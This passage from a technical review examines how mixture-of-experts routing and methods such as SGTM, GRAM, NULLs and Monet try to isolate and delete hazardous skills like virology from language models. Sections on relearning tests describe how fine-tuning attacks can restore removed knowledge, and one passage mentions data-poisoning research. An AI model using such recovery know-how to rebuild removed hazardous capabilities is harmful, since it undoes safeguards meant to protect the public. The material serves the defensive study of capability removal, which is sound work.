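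Training adjusts W along with all the other weights, but it doesn't reward sorting by subject. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the language-modelling loss scores only the route a token took, so training never compares that route with the alternatives. Because the router is a linear map, it gives similar representations similar scores. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves a bound on how far the scores of two similar tokens can differ, and confirms the pattern in five models. Experts therefore divide up the text by whatever the network already represents as similar, which could be subject, grammar or spelling.

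### Why balanced loads work against a rare skill

Left alone, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others stay undertrained. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write as

balance = N × Σ F_i × P_i

where N is the number of experts, F_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the router's average probability for that expert.

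Take eight experts with one chosen per token, and suppose the router is confident, so that P_i equals F_i. With equal loads, the balance term is 8 × 8 × (1/8)² = 1. Now reserve one expert for virology, which makes up 1% of the tokens. The other seven share the remaining 99%, or about 14.1% each, and the term rises to

8 × (0.01² + 7 × 0.1414²) ≈ 1.12

Training multiplies the balancing loss by a small coefficient and adds it to the main loss. With a coefficient of 0.01, reserving the expert adds about 0.0012 per token. Only one token in a hundred is about virology, so the reserved expert lowers the total loss only if it reduces the main loss on virology by more than about 0.12 per token. The balancing loss therefore discourages a dedicated expert for a rare skill but doesn't rule one out.

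Instead, training tends to lower the balance term by moving probability from the busy experts to the reserved one, which then starts handling ordinary text. This happens because F_i is a count and has no gradient, so the term changes with P_i at a rate of 8 × F_i, which is 0.08 for the reserved expert and 1.13 for each of the others. Once the reserved expert handles all the virology plus another 11.5% of the tokens, the term is back to 1. All the virology still goes through that expert, but deleting it would now damage a good deal else.

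*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) avoids this conflict by building its training data from equally large domains, which isn't possible for a naturally rare skill.

Specialization also depends on how many documents the program balances loads over. If a batch contains only a few, the program has to spread each document across all the experts, whatever its subject. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that balancing over the whole global batch produced experts with interpretable specialities and better performance, though training steps took 5.8% longer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two models of 16 billion parameters and finds clearer differences between domains in the one that balanced its loads without an added loss term. Some of the mixing in ordinary models is therefore a side effect of how developers balance them.

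### Topics, tokens or both

Early studies disagreed about what experts specialise in. In 2024, the French company Mistral compared routing in its Mixtral model across parts of the Pile, a text collection with sources such as GitHub and PubMed, and saw no obvious patterns by topic, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) recount in *RouterInterp*. The OpenMoE project concluded in the same year that routing depended mainly on the token itself, regardless of context. OLMoE's developers, by contrast, found that text from different domains went to markedly different experts.

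Later work has weakened the OpenMoE conclusion. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into computer code. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b sent the word to largely the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training. They also suggest that Mixtral's experts showed little specialization because of "sparse upcycling", which means building the experts from an ordinary network that has already been trained.

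Upcycling is probably not the whole explanation. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. Some experts received tokens from GitHub or scientific papers at well above their rate in the whole collection, but most experts received each source's tokens at about that rate or below it.

They then looked for finer patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it and grouped these by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single speciality, its features should all fall into one cluster, while 20 features chosen at random would cover about 16.6. The experts' features covered an average of 11.3 clusters in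 gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert, for example, responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues think such pairings are efficient, because subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Their test is somewhat biased against finding single-subject experts, since a broad field like medicine could fill several of the 50 clusters. But spices and preprocessor directives are hard to see as one field. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes another kind of specialization in the deeper layers, where experts perform narrow operations regardless of the text's subject, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

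Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to reconcile these findings in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They measured how much each neuron inside each expert contributed to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. In six models, the sets of neurons from two separate samples of the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for different domains and about 6% expected by chance. Vocabulary explains only part of this gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap, because at least 74% of it remained when the researchers counted only the few tokens that occurred in every domain.

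These neurons are spread unevenly across experts, though they do not fill whole experts. In Qwen3, an open-weight model, about 16% of the experts held a disproportionate share of a given domain's neurons. Those experts received 40% of that domain's routing and 14% of the routing from other domains.

The studies disagree partly because they apply different standards for specialisation. An expert that receives mathematics at three times the usual rate is specialised compared with chance, so a study that looks for preferences will count it. Deleting a skill requires much stronger specialisation. Removing the Qwen3 experts that favour a domain would leave the experts that handle the other 60% of it, and would also remove experts that every other domain uses.

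Deleting individual neurons might work better. When Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10% of neurons for code, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming benchmarks. Doing the same for mathematics cut scores on grade-school problems to about 1% or less. Removing 10% of neurons at random never lowered a score by more than 16 points, so the chosen neurons were clearly necessary for those skills. However, the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed, and some of those neurons were also important for other domains. The results therefore don't show that a developer could remove one skill and keep the rest.

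### Keeping each document in one pool of experts

If ordinary training mixes subjects within experts, a developer can change the training to separate them. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites an earlier observation that routing token by token often produces experts for shallow grammatical features, while routing whole sequences encourages experts for subjects. EMO combines the two approaches. For each document, it averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the experts with the highest averages as a pool. The router then selects eight experts from that pool for each token. The pool's size varies at random between documents, so the model learns to work with pools of any size. The method doesn't require subject labels because it treats each document as mostly about one subject.

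Wang, Bhagia and Min used this method to train a model on 1 trillion tokens. The model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. They needed global load balancing to keep training stable, because balancing within a few documents would have pushed each document's tokens out of that document's pool. They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the model on questions about that subject.

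| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, standard model | Loss of accuracy, EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| 12.5% | about 15 points | about 3 points |

With all its experts, EMO scored about the same as the standard model on subject knowledge and up to two points lower on some other tests.

This is good evidence that experts can form groups by subject. But the test measures whether a small group is enough to handle a subject, while removing a dangerous skill requires that the remaining experts can't perform it. A quarter of the experts might answer biology questions well while the other three-quarters could also answer many of them. EMO also has one expert that runs on every token, and deleting a subject's pool would leave that expert in place.

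### Monet: many small experts

Another approach is to make experts so small and numerous that they no longer have to combine subjects. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so they built each expert from two halves. In one version a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every pairing counts as an expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144. Expert (i, j) computes

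E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

where U_i and V_j are the two halves, b_i and c_j are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

Many of these experts have a recognisable theme, such as chemical compounds or American states. One responds to "Bay" in place names like the Bay Area and another to the same letters in "Bayesian", so they aren't just matching spellings.

Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router's probability for it was at least twice as high there as in any other subject. They then removed each subject's experts in turn and measured accuracy in 14 subjects. Accuracy in the targeted subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points, including 4.7 in biology and 3.2 in health, while accuracy in other subjects mostly changed little. These drops are larger than they look, because Monet models of this size averaged only about 35% on the benchmark and guessing gives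 25%.

No expert in OLMoE met the same standard for any subject, so the researchers instead removed the expert most active on each one. Scores fell across many subjects. Removing the main biology expert lowered OLMoE's biology score by 1.7 points, while removing the main chemistry expert lowered it by 6.7.

Programming languages separated more cleanly. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of problems that a code-trained Monet could solve within 100 attempts.

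| Experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in five others |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

Toxic language was harder to remove. Removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with it reduced the probability of a toxic reply to toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Removing 14.4% reduced the probability to 56%, but lowered benchmark scores by about one point.

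Monet's shared halves are a serious weakness for isolation. Each half belongs to 512 experts, so erasing both halves of one expert would damage 1,022 others. Blocking the pairing instead leaves the weights of both halves in the file, as with the switched-off sinks in NULLs.

### Moving tokens that conflict, and merging experts

*Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that moves tokens with conflicting gradients to other experts, whereas gradient surgery alters the gradients themselves. The method first calculates the gradient that each token produces in its expert, without updating the model, and averages these gradients over the expert's tokens. A token counts as conflicting if its gradient points far enough away from the average. An extra loss then lowers the router's score for sending that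 token to its current expert.

Suppose three tokens in an expert have the gradient (1, 0) and a fourth has (−1, 1). The average gradient is (0.5, 0.25), and its cosine with the fourth token's gradient is about −0.32, so the method would push that token toward another expert. Using the average leaves most tokens where they are, which keeps training stable. Yang and colleagues report that gradients within each expert became more consistent.

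This makes the gradients within each expert more consistent, but that consistency has little to do with subject. As with PCGrad, virology and harmless biology would stay together wherever their gradients agree. The extra loss also doesn't specify where a rejected token should go, so two virology tokens could end up in different experts.

*Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel, 2023) introduced SMEAR, which merges experts instead of choosing among them. It averages the experts' weights in proportions set by the router, then runs each example through the single merged expert. SMEAR outperformed routing by metadata, such as task or domain labels, which gives a developer who cares only about performance a reason to let the router learn its own assignment. But the method is unsuitable for isolation. Every expert with a nonzero share in the merged one also gets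 a share of the gradient, so forget data would update all of them.

### When a readable subject is also removable

A network can represent a subject clearly without storing it in separate weights. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three language models without experts, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four broad subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. A simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy.

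They then looked for neurons that were active mainly on one subject. For each neuron, they divided its average activity on one subject by the sum of its averages on all four, so a neuron equally active on all four scores 25% for each. Of 939,008 neurons, none reached 60% for any subject, and 99% stayed below 39%. When they repeated the analysis with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in place of the subjects, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons passed 60%.

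Switching off neurons showed the same pattern. Compared with switching off random neurons, switching off the 2% most selective for Chinese in the largest model raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 and the loss on English by 0.013. For the academic subjects, the damage to the targeted subject averaged at most 2.4 times the damage to the others. Code separated cleanly, but switching off its neurons also cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 16 to 24 points, although the problems are in English.

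Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a domain gets its own neurons only where its training text uses different tokens from the rest. Chinese and English text mostly update different weights, while questions about biology and physics share most of their words and grammar. Monet's results fit this idea, because programming languages separated more cleanly than academic subjects. The researchers inferred this explanation from comparing finished models and did not vary the training text. Their four subjects were also broad, and measuring activity could miss neurons that matter but are not very active.

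Zhou and colleagues did find domain neurons for mathematics and medicine, but they used a looser test. They took the top 6.25% of neurons, which always yields a set, even if each neuron is only slightly more active on its subject. The 60% rule requires one subject to dominate. Their five domains also included Chinese and code, which separate on either measure.

On this evidence, ordinary training is unlikely to give virology neurons or experts that a developer could remove afterwards, because virology shares so much vocabulary with the rest of biology. The developer therefore has to impose the separation during training. Methods such as SGTM and GRAM do this by using labels to decide which weights learn from the text, so the text doesn't have to be distinctive. How complete the separation is depends on how much the shared weights still learn about virology.

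## How much of the skill remains in the shared weights

Even when every label is correct, most of these methods let forget data change the shared weights through at least one route. The table lists the routes for each method.

| Method | Shared weights that labelled forget data can change |
|---|---|
| DEMix | Attention layers and embeddings, on every document |
| Gradient routing as Cloud and colleagues first applied it | Layers without a mask, and the output matrices of layers with one |
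| SGTM | Normalization layers (which only rescale numbers between other layers) and, in one experiment, the embeddings |
| GRAM | All of them, on a fraction p_as of skill batches: 0.3 for story topics, 0.5 for virology and the other real skills |
| NULLs | Backbone neurons, attention layers and embeddings, on every document |
| LoRA on a frozen base | None |

The SGTM experiment with open embeddings used children's stories in English and Spanish, and Spanish was the skill to remove. Many Spanish tokens never occur in English text, so Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the embedding table. Little of the skill seems to have leaked into the shared weights as a result. Even with 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the ablated model's final loss on Spanish was almost the same as that of a model never trained on Spanish.

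Biology shares far more with the text around it, and leaving some shared weights unmasked may matter more there. In one Wikipedia run, Shilov and colleagues let biology articles update the embeddings and the feedforward output matrices, hoping to improve the version of the model that keeps biology. After ablation, the model still predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computation, compared with 1% for the fully masked version and 5% for a model trained without the biology articles. The partly unmasked version also had four times as many reserved neurons and more labelled retain data, so the unmasked weights may not explain the whole difference.

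Masking also leaves in place any knowledge that the shared weights held before it began. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* applied SGTM's masking rule alone to an already trained mixture-of-experts model. With the removable experts deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. To move existing knowledge out, the paper's full method also keeps general text away from the removable experts and trains the router to treat hazardous and general text differently. Both additions were needed, since the score was 65.9% without the first and 70.2% without the second. SGTM's own results come from models trained with masking from the first step.

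### Why a high loss is weak evidence

After ablation, a model can have a high loss on a subject that it still knows well.

Suppose a model gives the word "virus" a probability of 0.2 where it is the right next word, for a loss of 1.6. Lowering the word's score by 5 cuts the probability to about 0.0017 and raises the loss to 6.4. Everything else the model has learned about viruses is intact, and adding 5 to the score restores the old loss. To avoid mistaking this kind of suppression for lost knowledge, Shilov and colleagues trained a small correction to each token's score before measuring the loss. They also checked the losses token by token and found that SGTM had raised the loss moderately across many biology tokens, so a few heavily suppressed words could not explain the increase.

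General damage can also raise the loss, and the two-weight model shows how masking can cause it. In this version, the forget example updates only the dedicated weight b, and its output, a + b, should be 1. A retain example, on which b is half as active, updates only the shared weight a, and its output, a + ½b, should be 0. Training ends at b = 2 and a = −1, which gives the correct output on both examples.

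Deleting b now leaves an output of −1 on both examples, so the model gets the retain example wrong as well as the forget example. The loss on the forget example is 2, four times that of an untrained model, which makes the removal look thorough. The shared weight a never learned from the forget example, but it learned to compensate for b, and it keeps that adjustment after b is deleted. If b is switched off whenever the model trains on retain data, as in SGTM, a stays at 0, b rises to 1, and deleting b does no harm.

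### What relearning tests found

Relearning tests help distinguish a suppressed skill from a missing one, because a suppressed skill usually comes back quickly during fine-tuning. The results depend heavily on how much fine-tuning the researchers allow.

In their experiment on stories about trees and forests, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forget stories. When every forget story was labelled, the unlearning method RMU had the highest loss before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning best. Expand, Route, Ablate, the first version of gradient routing, ended with a higher loss than RMU, but it had also made the model worse at ordinary stories. Once the researchers corrected for that, the two methods performed equally well, so gradient routing had not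 removed the skill any more deeply than RMU. Applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate worked better than either alone.

SGTM did much better in a far longer test. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their Wikipedia models on an even mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the data. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology.

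| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered: biology articles removed | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered: medicine, chemistry and earth science also removed | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The training corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the skill to the SGTM model took about two-thirds that much biology text, which is close to teaching the subject again.

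A worse model might also relearn more slowly, and SGTM had a slightly higher loss on general text than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models saved earlier in training, when their general loss was about as high as SGTM's. This time, SGTM recovered in about the same number of steps as the model filtered only for biology, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered model for only about the first 100 steps. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first than the biology-filtered model's, before the two curves merged. The researchers take this as a sign that SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially. Overall, the results suggest that SGTM resists relearning about as well as ordinary filtering, and that its earlier tie with strict filtering was partly due to its weaker general ability.

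Roland and colleagues compared GRAM and LoRA with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to assign equal probability to every token on forget data. In the test on children's stories, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios for those topics, where a ratio of 1 matches a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
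|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a frozen base | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt's effect almost disappeared. The figures for the other three methods rose by about the same amount, so GRAM ended level with filtering. LoRA's figures were lower partly because its base model was weaker at stories in general.

For virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, the researchers fine-tuned on 512 passages from each removed field. That is about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the field's training text for the 800-million-parameter model. They allowed up to 200 passes over this text and kept the best result. GRAM and LoRA again stayed close to filtering, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

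This attack used half a million tokens, so it is much weaker than the one in the SGTM test, which used 92 million. Roland and colleagues describe it as a model of a limited adversary, and they expect a larger budget to bring back part of the skill even in filtered models. They also kept the budget fixed as the models grew, so it fell from about 22% of the virology text for their smallest model to 0.2% for their largest. The larger models resisted relearning better under every method, but some of that improvement must come from the relatively smaller budget.

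To test NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned models on one part of the Harry Potter books and measured the loss on another. A standard model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within ten steps, while NULLs with the sinks off learned about as fast as a model that had never trained on the books. NPO trains a model to give the target text a lower probability. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would make the models reproduce passages from the books, and scored each passage by its length relative to the shortest prompt that produced it. NULLs with the sinks off scored about the same as the model that had never trained on the books.

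### Whether the gradients have to be blocked

These NULLs results come from a backbone that learns from every document, while GRAM masks many of the updates that would otherwise reach its shared weights. The two research groups disagree about whether the masking is needed.

Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference from other sources to gradually erase what the backbone learns. Their earlier work on memorization sinks provides some direct evidence for this. When one passage appeared every 40 training steps, a standard model repeatedly learned and forgot it, with larger swings than a model with sinks. In another run, the loss on repeated stories, measured with the sinks off, began to rise late in training, which suggests that the shared neurons were forgetting text they had memorised earlier.

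Roland and colleagues restrict gradients in an attempt to isolate skills better, and call this "a simple but potentially important methodological difference" from NULLs. They did not run NULLs on their data, and Ghosal and colleagues did not run GRAM on theirs. The closest evidence to a direct comparison is from three experiments that each changed part of a method.

The most informative experiment varied p_as, the chance that skill text updates GRAM's shared weights. With p_as at 0, the compute ratio for removed story topics was 0.78 after fine-tuning. With p_as at 1, which masks nothing, it was 0.97, close to that of a model trained on everything. The filtered models had a ratio of 0.87. Most of the training text was about other topics and updated the same shared weights throughout, but this interference did not erase the removed topics from them.

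Shilov and colleagues also found evidence for blocking updates when they tested an SGTM variant that partly resembles memorization sinks. It removed less biology knowledge than full masking at the same level of general ability. Unlike memorization sinks, though, the variant still blocked updates to the weights feeding the shared neurons, and it used one fixed group of dedicated neurons instead of a different set for each source.

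The third experiment counts against masking. In work on memorization sinks, Ghosal and colleagues divided the feedforward neurons into two groups. Repeated stories could update only one group, and all other stories could update only the other. Even with every neuron active, the model predicted new stories much worse than a standard model did. Deleting the neurons for repeated stories made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. The researchers prove that the same thing happens in a simplified linear network. The dedicated neuron's output changes the updates to the other neurons, so deleting it doesn't produce the model you would get by training without the memorised example. The same compensation left a at −1 in the two-weight model. This is a sound objection to masking alone, and it is consistent with the broken sentences from Expand, Route, Ablate. It applies less to SGTM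 and GRAM, which often train the shared weights with the dedicated ones switched off.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. In the two-weight model, suppose the rest of the data require an output of t from the shared weight a, and b is off on those data. Training then moves toward a = t and b = 1 − t whether the forget data update both weights or only b. If they update both, a can overshoot t, and a short run may end before it comes back down. Blocking the forget data's updates to a prevents this overshoot.

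GRAM trained its models on the stories once, while NULLs trained on Wikipedia seven times and on each memorised story 128 times. Interference therefore had much longer to take effect in the NULLs experiments, which also aimed to remove individual documents rather than a broad skill. For a broad skill and a single pass over the data, the p_as results are the best evidence available, and they favour blocking.

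### Skills that overlap with what the developer keeps

In that small model, a ends at t whether or not the forget data can update it, and filtering out the forget data gives the same result. Training on the retain data produces that part of the skill, so no restriction on the forget data can remove it.

Cloud and colleagues call an unwanted skill entangled when it overlaps with useful ones. For example, much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A developer who filters out only weapons-related text may leave enough general biology for the model to work out the rest, while a filter broad enough to prevent that would make the model useless for biology. Cloud and colleagues hope that gradient routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than a filter can. But they concede that removing an ability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it, so they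 claim only that routing might give a better trade-off. Roland and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think clean separation may be impossible with any method when the overlap is heavy.

On Wikipedia, biology had a small but measurable overlap with related subjects. Leaving out only the biology articles reduced the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science by as much as training with 7% less computation would have. When those subjects were left out too, the model needed only 25 more steps to relearn biology. However, an encyclopedia and a 254-million-parameter model make this an easy test, and a larger model might infer much more about biology from related fields.

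Overlap also explains part of the trouble with unlearning after training. Ghosal and colleagues trained one model on repeated ordinary stories, and another on repeated stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then searched for the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switched them off. One of their two search methods removed the random strings very effectively but worked much less well on the ordinary stories. They also prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent won't converge to a solution that stores a memorised example separately from general features, because it tends towards solutions with small weights, and reusing an existing feature takes less weight than building a new one.

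Training can reduce this overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies the fraction of training steps that use SGTM, which produces models whose knowledge of biology is mixed with other knowledge to different degrees. Unlearning biology does more damage to other knowledge when the two are more mixed. Partial isolation could therefore help prepare a model for later unlearning, which would fit the good result that Cloud and colleagues got by applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate.

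Whether losing related knowledge is a fault depends on what the developer wants to prevent. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a clean-up step used alone suppressed the model's answers on the hazardous-knowledge test but left its knowledge of adjacent subjects in place. Deleting the removable experts took away both, which makes the hazardous skill harder to rebuild but also leaves ordinary users with a model that has less knowledge of those subjects.

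## What happens when examples are mislabelled

A classifier that sorts a whole training corpus will miss some forget data. How much the shared weights learn from a missed example depends on whether the dedicated weights are active when the model trains on it. We can see why in the two-weight model, where the output should again be 1 on every forget example but a fraction u of those examples is now unlabelled.

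Filtering drops the labelled examples, so only the unlabelled ones train a. Strict separation sends labelled examples through b alone and unlabelled ones through a alone, which has the same effect on a. In both cases the output on an unlabelled example is just a, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each such example closes a tenth of the gap between a and 1. After n of them,

a = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

so a approaches 1 however small u is. Better labelling only delays this.

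Under gradient masking, both weights contribute to the output on every forget example. Write e = 1 − a − b for the remaining error. A labelled example raises b by 0.1e and leaves a unchanged, while an unlabelled one raises both by 0.1e. With the examples in random order, a grows on average u times as fast as b. Both start at 0, so a stays at about u × b, and training stops when a + b = 1:

a = u / (1 + u) and b = 1 / (1 + u)

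The table gives the value of a, the part of the skill that deleting b can't remove.

| Forget examples without a label | Filtering or strict separation, after 100 forget examples | The same, after 1,000 | Masking, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

This is the earlier formula for GRAM, with u in place of p_as. The shared weight learns from an example when its label is missing, just as it does when GRAM leaves an example unmasked by design.

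The formula assumes that the examples come in random order and that there is one shared weight for each dedicated one. If all the unlabelled examples came first, both weights would reach 0.5, leaving no error for the labelled examples to correct. With 31 shared weights and one dedicated weight, the shared weights would together end up producing 31u / (1 + 31u) of the output, which is 86% at u = 0.2. By this calculation, masking would hardly help a network with few dedicated weights.

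Real networks have done much better than that. In a plain sum, every weight that an example updates gets the same gradient, but in a network, a weight's gradient depends partly on how active the neurons around it are. Most of the later learning about a subject can therefore happen in neurons that already respond to it.

### Absorption

For absorption to occur, labelled examples must build features in the dedicated weights that are useful for a broader range of text. Cloud and colleagues say that absorption may then strengthen these features, presumably because unlabelled examples also update the dedicated weights. Absorption can't happen in DEMix, because a feature in an inactive expert doesn't help another expert predict unlabelled text.

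Cloud and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelling on their 28-million-parameter model, with stories about trees as the forget data. They hid the labels of some forget stories and treated them as retain data, then compared their own method (Expand, Route, Ablate) with filtering and DEMix. The DEMix model had one forget expert and one retain expert in each layer. They trained at least five models per setting and measured how much the loss on forget stories rose after removal.

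DEMix failed at every labelling level tested below 100%. Deleting its forget experts lowered the loss on tree stories, so the model got better at the skill it was supposed to lose. The retain experts had trained on the unlabelled tree stories as well as the much larger set of other stories, while the forget experts had trained only on the labelled tree stories.

Expand, Route, Ablate kept its lead over filtering after fine-tuning on 64 forget stories. But the model had also become worse at retain stories, and such general damage is likely to raise the loss on forget stories too, so some of the lead may not reflect better removal. The DEMix result is clearer, because general damage would have raised its loss.

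### Measuring what the missed examples teach

Shilov and colleagues ran a cleaner test of SGTM on the bilingual children's stories, because they knew the true language of each one. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens and moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. Filtering quickly became less effective, and the loss on Spanish dropped sharply once even a few Spanish stories got through. With SGTM, the loss on Spanish fell much more slowly and stayed higher than with either filtering or the original form of gradient routing at every error rate above zero.

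SGTM did worse on English than filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was the same as the filtered model's about 80% of the way through that model's training. SGTM still did better when the two were compared at equal English loss.

To express the leakage in tokens, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This told them how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. They then computed

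leakage ratio = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to match the ablated model's loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second count to the first is about 0.007. For filtering, this ratio is 1 by definition, because an ordinary model trains on every missed token.

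For the 64-million-parameter model, the leakage ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The ratio fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the dedicated part stayed at one attention head and 64 neurons per layer and so became a smaller share of the network. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If documents that filters miss behave the same way, filters would have to become more accurate as models grow.

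The leakage ratio probably makes SGTM look somewhat better than it is. The ratio is calculated from a loss, so general damage that makes the ablated model worse at Spanish also lowers it. For this measurement, the researchers also left out the correction for suppressed words that they used in their other tests. The scaling trend covers only very small models, and Spanish is easy to separate from English. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of about 150 to 1.

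### Do unlabelled examples update the dedicated weights?

The leakage figures show the result of absorption but not how it happens, so Shilov and colleagues gave a trained SGTM model new stories in both languages, with all masks off, and measured the gradients. They divided the size of each group's gradient by the size of its weights because the shared group is far larger.

By this measure, Spanish stories mostly updated the dedicated weights and English stories mostly updated the shared ones. The dedicated weights also got much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, and absorption predicts both results.

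The shared weights are harder to explain. They got gradients of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger for English, although the earlier tests suggest they learn little from unlabelled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For example, many Spanish updates might cancel each other out or change something other than knowledge of Spanish.

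The model in this test had also trained with perfect labels. The measurement shows where the model would learn unlabelled Spanish once the dedicated weights already encode the language, but absorption also has to work early in training, before either group of weights encodes any Spanish.

### Biology that the labels miss

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues added no artificial errors because the labels already contained many. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers labelled each article with only its highest-scoring topic. An article on a disease might therefore be labelled as medicine even if half of it explained the biology of a bacterium.

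A filter that removes only the biology articles leaves biology passages in other articles. A stricter filter also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science, along with much that has nothing to do with biology. SGTM had a higher final loss on biology than the models trained with either filter. On the three neighbouring subjects, its loss fell between theirs and matched that of an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. The equivalent reduction was 7% for the biology filter and 67% for the stricter one.

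Shilov and colleagues take this as evidence that SGTM copes with realistic label noise. The SGTM model trained on the medical articles and retained some of their medical content, but it ended up with less biology knowledge than the model whose filtered training data still included those articles. They found the same pattern when they used military topics as the forget data, with history, biography and transport as the neighbouring subjects.

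The evidence is indirect, because nobody counted how much biology the labels had missed. The fall in medicine, chemistry and earth science is also much larger than removing the biology articles alone would cause. The dedicated weights probably absorbed some of these subjects too, because absorption depends on which features are useful for a text and so does not separate biology from the medicine that relies on it.

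### Half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels in larger models and on more realistic skills. They trained 400-million-parameter models on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, and hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabelled text as general text. In GRAM, the core and all four modules were active on unlabelled text and learned from it.

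The table gives compute ratios after removing all four skills.

| Method | General text | Removed skills |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, half the labels | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering, half the labels | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a frozen base, half the labels | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The gap on removed skills is far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01. This is especially striking because GRAM's shared weights could learn from every unlabelled passage and, since p_as was 0.5, from about half of the labelled skill batches. GRAM lost some performance on general text, but its 0.96 is still better than the 0.92 of a model trained on data filtered with perfect labels. Roland and colleagues think the methods with missing labels did better than that model because they could learn something useful for general text from the specialist material.

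GRAM needed some changes to get this result. Roland and colleagues shrank each module from about 10% to 1.25% of the width of the baseline's feedforward network, and made the core slightly narrower than usual. Smaller modules may help because unlabelled text is mostly general, and a large module active on all of it could learn general knowledge that deleting the module would then remove. They also sampled labelled skill text three or four times as often as normal, which would have helped the modules specialise.

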